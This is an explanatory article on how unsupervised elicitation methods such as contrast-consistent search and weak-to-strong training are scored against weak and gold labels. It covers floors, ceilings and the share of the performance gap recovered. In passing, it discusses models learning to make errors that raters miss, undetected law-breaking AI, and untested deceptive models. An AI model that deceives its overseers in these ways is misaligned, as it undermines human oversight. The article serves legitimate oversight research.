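# Judging unsupervised elicitation against weak and gold labels

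## Why methods that need no labels are tested on labelled tasks

Unsupervised elicitation techniques try to get a language model to give the correct answers it is capable of giving, without training it on labels from outside. A label is an answer attached to a question, such as "True" beside a factual claim. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which reads yes-or-no answers from a model's internal activity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed internal coherence maximization, which trains a model further on labels it predicted itself. Both methods were meant for questions that people cannot answer reliably, but most of their tests used questions that people had already answered.

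### What a base model contains and what it outputs

These methods usually start from a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It has not yet had any further training on instructions or feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes the base version of GPT-4 as good at continuing text but not ready to follow instructions.

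Wen and colleagues illustrate TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with the claim "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston." The prompt continues "I think this Claim is", and the next word, True or False, counts as the model's answer. The claim is true, but a base model predicts text. If enough people have written about San Francisco as damp and foggy, False might be the more likely next word, even when the network also encodes accurate rainfall figures.

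Later training does not necessarily fix this. If human raters reward answers that look right, a model can learn to make the errors that raters miss. Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that both problems come from what the training rewards, not from what the model can do, so making models larger will probably not fix them. They also argued that representing truth is useful for predicting text, which gives some reason to look for such a representation inside the network.

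In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what a model knows and what it outputs. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher score. They scored the same answers in two ways, once from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs and once with a small classifier trained on its internal states. On about 1,700 factual questions, measured knowledge was higher with the classifier for all three models they tested, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

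This is good evidence that outputs understate what a network encodes, but the experiment used instruction-tuned models rather than base models. The classifier also learned from labelled answers to other questions, so the experiment shows that a researcher with labels can find the hidden knowledge but leaves open whether a researcher without them could.

### Eliciting and teaching

Eliciting a capability means bringing out something the model already has, while teaching means adding something it lacked. If the pretraining text included climate tables for the three cities, a small intervention may be enough to get the right answer about rainfall. If the text included nothing on the subject, someone has to supply the facts.

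Latent and absent capabilities are hard to tell apart from a model's scores. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two can give the same score before training, and that both scores can rise with more data. Researchers have tried other ways to distinguish them.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw it around what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that extends the set is what they call creation. Their reasoning uses a standard result about reward training that holds a model near its starting point. The best reachable distribution over responses is

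q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability for response y to prompt x, R is the reward and β sets how tightly the training holds the model in place. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. A rare response can therefore become common, and a benchmark score can jump, with nothing new learned. A response that the base model would practically never produce stays out of reach unless its reward advantage is enormous.

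Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. They go through the training examples in order, record how badly the model predicts each label just before training on it, and subtract the fully trained model's average error on fresh examples:

EDL = Σᵢ [loss on label i before training on it − final loss on fresh examples]

The sum, called excess description length, estimates how much generalizable information the training put into the model. A follow-up, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less of it than teaching does to reach comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern with parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Training only 10 to 100 of them, chosen at random, recovered up to half the gap between a base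 model and a fully fine-tuned one.

So the boundary can be measured, though it depends on the budget and the task. It matters here because a method without outside labels has hardly any source of new facts, so its best possible result depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Labels, prompts and scores

A gold label is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct, which for the rainfall claim is True. A weak label comes from a less reliable source, such as a smaller model or a single hurried annotator who remembers the fog and writes False. The difference in reliability can be small. For Alpaca, a collection of paired assistant responses, Wen and colleagues used one person's preference per pair as the human training label. Their gold label for testing was a majority vote of four people, which is still an opinion, though a better-supported one.

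Researchers can get an answer from a model in several ways. In zero-shot prompting, they present the claim alone and compare the probabilities of True and False as the next word. In few-shot prompting, they put other claims, with their labels, before it. Neither method changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts them by continuing the training on a set of labelled examples. Probing leaves the parameters unchanged. Researchers feed in the claim, record the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) and train a small classifier on them to sort true claims from false ones.

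Few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and probing can often use gold labels, weak labels or labels that a model generated itself. A researcher can therefore compare these kinds of labels fairly by keeping the method fixed and changing only the labels.

Accuracy is the share of answers that agree with the gold labels. The other common score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and 0.5 is chance. The two can come apart, as they do with these invented scores for the rainfall claim and three easier ones:

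| Claim | Gold label | Model's score for "True" | Answer at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | 0.45 | False |
| 22 + 59 = 237 | False | 0.30 | False |
| San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston | True | 0.25 | False |
| London is the capital of France | False | 0.05 | False |

This model leans towards False on every claim, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But the true claim scores higher than the false one in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Moving the cut-off to 0.4 would raise accuracy to 75% without changing the AUROC. Calculating either metric requires the gold labels.

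### Hiding the answer key

The tasks these methods are meant for have no gold labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Disagreement can also leave a task without gold labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies the same approach to moral judgement, where people disagree about the framework and so about the right label.

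If people label such tasks anyway, a model trained on the labels may learn the labellers' mistakes, which is the argument for doing without labels. But Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of their 2025 work, that a person still has to describe the task.

If nobody knows the right answers to a task, researchers can't check whether a method that uses no labels has found them. They therefore test these methods on ordinary benchmarks, whose questions people can answer. They run the method on the questions without the labels, then use the labels for a separate set of test questions to measure how often the method is right.

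Canavan and colleagues state that a method may use no information about the labels during training, including how many are true and how many are false. They score the method against the gold labels of a held-out test set, though they acknowledge that a real task of this kind would have no such labels.

Keeping the labels hidden takes care. Wen and colleagues thought their first results were too good to be true, so they copied the dataset into a new file without labels and ran the method again, and one of them repeated the work on another model with separate code. These checks guard against accidentally training on the labels, but labels also affect the results through the researcher's choices. Contrast-consistent search sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true, so in 2022 Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one.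 They also balanced each dataset between the two answers, which can't be done precisely without the labels.

Using labels to choose between two readings of a method's output reveals only one bit of information about the labels, and the choice has little effect on the result when accuracy is far above 50%. Repeated scoring is a concern for derivative and original methods alike, because it favours whatever happens to suit the benchmark.

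Each time researchers check the test labels, they can keep the variants that did well and drop the rest. Burns and colleagues disclosed in 2023 that they had checked against gold labels many times while refining their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, object to another shortcut, stopping a run when its accuracy peaks. In real use, there would be no labelled data to show where the peak was.

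### A floor and a ceiling

A method's score of 70% under these rules would be impressive if the same model scored 50% with a plain prompt and 72% with every gold label available, but poor if those scores were 69% and 95%. Researchers therefore report a floor, the score a method has to beat, and a ceiling, the same model's score when it learns from gold labels.

Zero-shot accuracy can serve as the floor, and it needs no labels. Weak supervision is a more demanding floor because it is what people would otherwise use. In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of a fallible human. The small model labels the data, a larger model trains on those labels, and the small model's accuracy is the floor. Wen and colleagues compare their method with training on labels from people.

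The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on gold labels. Burns and colleagues describe it as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows. That description holds only if the training elicits knowledge the model already has and adds none. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the gap between the gold-label score and the unsupervised scores widened when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, and they suspect that the larger runs taught the model something new. A method can fall short of such a ceiling even if it elicits all the knowledge the model had before training. A score's position between floor and ceiling can also be expressed as the share of the gap recovered.

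### From hidden labels to missing ones

This design assumes that a method that works when researchers hide the labels will also work when no labels exist. A fair argument for this is that an algorithm that uses no labels runs the same way whether or not they exist. The hidden-label test is also available now and gives quick feedback, while the real problem cannot yet be studied directly, according to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

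Benchmark questions may differ from the questions these methods are meant for. People can answer benchmark questions, so the answers, or something close to them, have probably appeared in the pretraining text. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make elicitation look easier than it will be for knowledge that no person has written down. They tested one case without that advantage, using an older image classifier to supervise stronger vision models whose pretraining had included no class labels. The stronger models still did much better than their supervisor. This result is encouraging, but classifying images is quite different from judging a million lines of code.

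The second difference they raised concerns human error. A future model may predict very well what people would say, including their mistakes. The rainfall claim is true, and a well-informed person would also judge it true, so a method that predicted the person's verdict instead of the truth would still be scored as correct. The verdict and the truth differ only on questions that people get wrong, and a benchmark with trustworthy labels contains few of those.

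Ordinary benchmarks also meet conditions that real tasks may not. Shrivastava and colleagues list three such conditions behind their own results: roughly equal numbers of true and false items, no common feature of the data that is more salient to the model than truth, and an objective answer to every question. A search for malicious code would not meet the first condition, since most code is harmless.

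If the assumption fails in use, the failure may go unnoticed, because the method will still return labels and there will be no gold labels to check them against. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures and recommend testing on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended task. Those datasets need gold labels too, so researchers must still infer how a method will perform where no gold labels exist from how it performs where they are only hidden from it.

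## Scoring contrast-consistent search against zero-shot prompts and a labelled probe

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and compared it with zero-shot prompting and a probe trained on gold labels. Later work on unsupervised elicitation has kept much of this design, including one step that uses the test labels.

### Building contrast pairs

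CCS relies on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. Researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so one text must be right and the other wrong, as with "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They can use any two answers that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for the film review "I loved this movie".

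The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last word of each, usually in the last layer. This gives two lists of numbers per question, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

The two lists differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that picked up only the last word would be useless, since it would give every question the same answer. To remove that difference, the researchers calculate the mean activations of all the "Yes" texts (μ⁺) and of all the "No" texts (μ⁻), and subtract from each text the mean of its own group:

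φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺  and  φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network had only two activations, one that depends on the last word and one that depends on truth:

| Text | Activations | Mean of its group | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3.0, 2.4) | (3.0, 1.0) | (0, 1.4) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−1.0, 0.15) | (−1.0, 1.0) | (0, −0.85) |

The first number is now zero for both texts, and the second still separates them.

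The subtraction makes most sense when about half the questions have the answer "Yes". If every answer were "Yes", every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the group mean should remove information about truth along with information about the last word. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to maths problems, and CCS did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when half were. They were surprised that when every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as when half were correct, or better.

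### Training the probe

The probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the list of weights, and p(x) is the probability that text x is true. If the weights in the example are 0 and 1 and b is 0, the "Yes" text gets σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80 and the "No" text gets σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.30.

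With labels, researchers could adjust the weights until true texts scored high and false ones low. CCS instead adjusts them to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two texts, they are:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. The example pair has a consistency loss of (0.80 − 0.70)² = 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.30² = 0.09, so its total is 0.10. Other pairs of probabilities compare with it as follows:

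| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Minimising either loss alone can produce a probe that doesn't distinguish true from false. Giving every text 0.5 brings the consistency loss to zero, and giving every text 0 brings the confidence loss to zero. The sum of the two losses penalises both solutions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a later replication, points out that a probe giving every text the same number has a loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches at 0.4.

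The table also shows why the mean subtraction matters. On the example's raw activations, a probe that used only the first number, with b = −1, would assign 0.88 to the "Yes" text and 0.12 to the "No" text. It would answer "Yes" to everything, yet its loss would be about 0.01, much lower than the 0.10 of the probe that uses truth.

Burns and colleagues included the confidence loss to stop the probe from answering 0.5 for everything, but accuracy seems to depend on it for other reasons too. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well with a Llama 2 model. They used a symmetric version of the confidence loss, which also rewards probabilities near 1. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Blocking the 0.5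 solution by other means did not restore accuracy.

Their explanation is that the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and that the difference between the two texts of a pair is often one of those directions. So the accuracy of CCS may come less from the logical property that motivated it than from the prominence of the feature it finds. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* also proves that features other than knowledge can satisfy the consistency condition.

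Accuracy can also depend on the random weights that training starts from. Across 30 random starts on one dataset of sentence pairs, Schouten and Bloem got accuracies from 49% to 90%, though on several other datasets accuracy hardly varied between starts. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

### Reading off an answer

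The probability that the answer is "Yes" has two estimates, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the cats question, the average is ½(0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75. This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes" if high numbers mean "true".

Comparing the two texts is easier than judging either one alone. If a probe gave the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.7, it would rate two contradictory statements as probably true, but the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.7 would be 0.6, so a "Yes" answer would still be correctly chosen. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) used a small T5 model and a set of yes-or-no questions, and found that the probe's 0.5 boundary did not cleanly separate individual true texts from false ones.

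The replication found the same kind of inconsistency on test questions. Probes often rated both texts of a pair as true or both as false, and the loss was sometimes worse than the 0.20 that a constant answer would get. Accuracy stayed high because the probes usually rated the right text higher. Burns replied that the split between training and test questions matters less for a method without labels, since it could train on the questions of interest. That is reasonable if the aim is correct answers, but high accuracy doesn't show that the probe's numbers behave like probabilities of truth.

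### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text implies another, story endings, yes-or-no reading questions and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, balanced between the two answers. They used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged the results.

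They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting in two forms, plain and calibrated. Calibration shifts the cut-off so that each answer comes out half the time, which corrects for a model that favours one word. For the labelled probe, they used logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, on the same activations. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression on labels |
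|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| **Mean without T0** | **62.8** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |

Across the five models other than T0, CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than calibrated zero-shot prompting and 12.5 points less accurate than the labelled probe. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across phrasings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

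Burns and colleagues put the sampling error of these means at no more than about 0.8 points, so the 4-point lead is unlikely to come from the particular questions they drew. But that estimate doesn't account for the choice of models and datasets, and the lead varies a lot between models. It is 12.7 points for T5 and −2.2 for RoBERTa. Without T5, the lead averages less than 2 points across the other four models. On GPT-J, the model most like the base models in later studies, CCS led by 5.7 points but was only 61.7% accurate.

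### Misleading the model's output

A model's output agrees with the information it encodes about truth on many ordinary questions, so a probe that only picked up what the model was about to output could still reach a decent average accuracy. To tell such a probe from one that picks up the encoded information, researchers need questions that the model answers wrongly even though it still encodes the correct answer.

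Burns and colleagues tried to create such questions by putting absurd answers before each prompt, such as that people in the United States live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model trained to continue text might follow the pattern and answer the next question wrongly too.

The prefix lowered the calibrated zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS probe must therefore have used something that the prefix did not disturb. Average accuracy on normal prompts could not have shown this, because the two methods differ by less than 2 points there.

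The prefix had little effect on the other models, and GPT-J's calibrated zero-shot accuracy rose by 3 points. The cause of UnifiedQA's drop is unclear, because a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. On film reviews, the original prefix made UnifiedQA more likely to output irrelevant words, many of them numbers, instead of "positive" or "negative". It may have lowered accuracy more by obscuring the task than by encouraging false answers.

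The result also depended on where the researchers placed the probe. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The stable CCS result came from the encoder, which they had chosen because it generally gave a lower loss. With the decoder, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the zero-shot score had.

In another test, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so the output at the last word should contain little information about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy and an adapted form of calibrated zero-shot prompting reached 71.6%. Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that CCS can find information that a model's output does not show. Neither test involved a model with a reason to deceive, and the researchers knew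 of no existing way to test that case.

### Zero-shot prompting as the floor

Calibration raised the zero-shot mean from 62.8% to 67.2%, which cut CCS's lead from 8.4 points to 4. The share of the gap recovered depends on which zero-shot score is used as the floor. The calibrated score is fairer, because a method shouldn't get credit for discovering knowledge when it has only corrected a bias toward one word.

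*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) studies cases where probes and outputs disagree, and attributes most of them to different ways of arriving at a prediction and only a few to deception. According to a talk on the paper, probes do better because they are better calibrated. This seems to come from comparing a probe that has had many examples with a prompt that has none.

But calibration assumes that half the answers are "Yes", which was true here because the researchers had balanced the data. If one of a hundred scripts were malicious, an even split would flag fifty, and at least 49 of those would be harmless.

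The zero-shot baseline for RoBERTa and DeBERTa also involved human labels, though from another task. These models can't easily answer zero-shot prompts, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned them on a labelled dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same fine-tuned models for CCS, so the comparison is fair, but the results for these two models don't show how either method performs without any labels.

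### A labelled probe as the ceiling

CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true from false, which can be tested by training a logistic regression probe on labelled data. With RoBERTa, the labelled probe reached 79.8% accuracy, so a useful direction existed. CCS reached 62.1%, so it failed to find that direction or one as good. If both scores had been low, the activations might have lacked a useful direction.

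This ceiling applies to a linear probe on one layer, with at most 600 labelled questions per dataset, so it is not a limit on everything a model knows. Other methods can match or exceed it. For T0, calibrated zero-shot prompting tied with the labelled probe at 90.5%, though T0 is an unusual case because of its earlier training on the datasets.

Later researchers kept the labelled probe. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for experiments of this kind, includes logistic regression as the upper bound. Canavan and colleagues use a supervised probe as the ceiling for probes and add few-shot prompting with gold labels as a ceiling for prompts. Separate ceilings are a sensible refinement, since a probe and a prompt may have different limits even on the same model.

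### Questions with two answers

CCS needs two answers to build a contrast pair, so Burns and colleagues converted every task to a choice between two answers. One dataset sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, so for each entry they offered the right topic and a random wrong one.

Reducing each question to two options puts every dataset on the same scale, with chance at about 50%, and makes the averages in the table possible. It also makes some tasks easier, since a topic question now has one wrong option instead of 13. Someone also has to supply the right answer as one of the options. A model asked to write a proof or a program would have to produce a candidate before CCS could judge it. Burns and colleagues left questions beyond the yes-or-no format, and questions without clear-cut answers, for future work.

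### Which side of the probe means "true"

The last two rows of the loss table have the same total, although one pair means "Yes" and the other "No". If a probe gave 0.9 to every true text and 0.1 to every false one, swapping the two values would leave the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues needed the test labels to choose between the two readings.

Keeping the higher score gives even a useless probe a small boost. Flipping a coin for each of 400 questions and keeping the higher score would give about 52% accuracy on average. The boost can be larger when a probe's errors are correlated across questions, which is one reason even untrained random probes can score well above 50%.

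Burns and colleagues chose which side of the probe's output counted as true separately for each test set. This matters in their transfer tests, where a probe trained on one dataset answers questions from another. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. If it had put true answers on the high side for reviews and on the low side for news topics, it would have counted as accurate on both, even though a user without labels would have got the news topic answers reversed.

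Later studies also used labels to choose between the two readings. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with their own method, they reported its results for the better reading and the best layer of the network. Choosing among many layers takes more information from the labels than choosing between two readings. Even with this help, CCS reached only 67% on maths problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. Canavan and colleagues chose the reading with the higher AUROC. EleutherAI, a research group, used a set of labelled examples to choose the reading in its follow-up to CCS.

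Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to do without labels, using sentences joined by "and". Joining a true claim to a false one always gives a false claim, so these sentences can be used to tell true from false. Negation can't be used this way because it treats the two symmetrically.

Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "London is the capital of France" in the other. If the sorting is right, one claim is true and the other false, but researchers don't yet know which. "Cats are mammals and London is the capital of France" must then be false, so they can run the probe on this sentence and take the group it lands in as the false group. Joining the claims with "or" gives a sentence that must be true, which serves as a second check.

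The procedure needs a model that can evaluate joined claims, and a single pair could mislead if CCS sorted one of the claims wrongly. Suppose a probe sorts 71% of claims correctly, half the claims are true and its errors are independent. When it puts two claims in different groups, the joined claim is false about 79% of the time. A vote over many pairs would be safer, provided the probe also sorts joined claims better than chance. Burns and colleagues described the idea only as possible in principle.

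## Calculating how much of a performance gap is recovered

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting (the floor) and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels (the ceiling). Researchers often summarize such results as the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the method recovers. This calculation comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of weak supervision, in which Burns and colleagues used a small model's accuracy as the floor. Choosing a different floor can more than double the score for the same results.

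### Training a large model on a small model's labels

The small model stood in for a fallible human supervisor. For each pair of a small and a large base model, Burns and colleagues took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on one part of the training data, with gold labels. Its score on the test questions is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled another part of the data, and they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. The large model's score is the weak-to-strong performance.
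3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on gold labels. Its score is the strong ceiling performance.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 1 means the large model, or student, learned as much from weak labels as from gold ones. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0. The student has to fit the weak labels well enough to learn the task, but not so well that it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

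The experiment with image classifiers shows the arithmetic. The older classifier, AlexNet, labelled photographs, and Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on two newer networks with those labels. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Newer network | AlexNet | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | Probe trained on gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58 |
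| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42 |

The ResNet-50 probe gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points. The ViT probe gained 7.6 points and was the better classifier, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11 points higher. A high PGR means that training on weak labels achieved most of the improvement that gold labels would have. A model with a high PGR may still perform worse than another model with a low one.

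### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. The experiments covered three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model predicts the best move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

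Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

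Burns and colleagues tried to stop students from learning their supervisors' mistakes by adding a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. In effect, it changes the label on each example to

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true, while the student's own answer rounds to 1. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student trains towards its own answer. α rose gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

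With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. For smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also relies on the labels being roughly balanced, because the researchers set the cut-off so that half of each batch rounded to 1. That was a good assumption here, since they had roughly balanced the datasets themselves. They report that this step usually made little difference, though it helped significantly in a few cases.

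On chess, bootstrapping was more successful. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR, especially for large students, but bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Unsupervised fine-tuning raised PGR in reward modelling by about 10 to 20 points. Before training the student on weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the responses people had disliked, without showing it which responses people preferred. This might make the relevant concepts more salient to the model.

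The fine-tuning also improved models trained on gold labels, so the ceiling model received the same extra step. With the old ceiling, PGR would have included the general benefit of seeing more relevant text. The ceiling needs the same adjustment for any change that would also help a model trained on gold labels.

Using gold labels to decide when to stop training can also raise PGR. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best test accuracy gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping by agreement with the weak labels. Burns and colleagues called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. In reward modelling, combining this kind of stopping with unsupervised fine-tuning raised PGR to 30–40%, so that range overstates what someone without gold labels could achieve.

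### A replication and later changes

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where it could be measured. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, so there was almost no gap to recover.

This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker, because although this loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, the average improvement wasn't statistically significant in either of EleutherAI's two tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). That is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at roughly this scale. EleutherAI also had students relabel their own training data and tried several probes, but none of these changes consistently raised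 PGR.

The two sets of PGRs are not directly comparable, since EleutherAI calculated them from AUROC and Burns and colleagues from accuracy.

Later work has mostly kept the formula but changed the experiment. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and ratio. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) moved from yes-or-no questions to maths problems with written solutions, and used ready-made chat models as supervisors instead of training one.

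Researchers have also tested students on data unlike their training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its weak supervisor in 11 of 19 cases with corrupted images, giving a negative PGR. The nearly universal success in 2023 may therefore depend partly on drawing training and test questions from the same source.

### How the floor decides the score

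CCS has no weak supervisor, so its results don't give a PGR in the original sense. The same arithmetic works with any stated floor:

share of the gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The mean accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS in 2022 give three quite different shares, all with the labelled probe's 83.7% as the ceiling:

| Floor | Floor's accuracy (%) | Points gained by CCS | Points between floor and ceiling | Share recovered |
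|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 0.24 |
| Uncalibrated zero-shot | 62.8 | 8.4 | 20.9 | 0.40 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 0.63 |

CCS is equally accurate in every row. The reason for the difference is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

share = 1 − (ceiling − method) / (ceiling − floor)

CCS falls 12.5 points short of the ceiling whichever floor is used. Lowering the floor widens the gap, so the same shortfall is a smaller part of it and the share of the gap recovered goes up. This holds for any method that scores below its ceiling, so researchers can make such a method look better by choosing a weaker baseline.

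The calibrated floor is the fairest of the three for judging what CCS adds to prompting. Chance is a reasonable floor for measuring how much of the labelled probe's advantage over guessing is recovered by CCS without labels. But 0.63 would be misleading as a measure of improvement over prompting, since a prompt alone could achieve most of those 21.2 points.

The share of the gap recovered also depends on the choice of ceiling. On some of the language tasks in the 2023 study, linear probes trained on gold labels averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning on gold labels averaged 82%. A hypothetical method that scored 70% from a floor of 60% would recover 83% of the gap to the probe but only 45% of the gap to the fine-tuned model.

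### Small gaps and negative scores

T0's developers had trained it on most of the test datasets, and its calibrated zero-shot accuracy equalled that of its labelled probe, at 90.5%. With no gap between them, the share recovered is undefined. If uncalibrated zero-shot accuracy (87.9%) is used as the floor instead, the gap is 2.6 points. CCS scored 77.6%, which is 10.3 points below that floor, so its share is −4.0. If chance is used as the floor, its share is 0.68.

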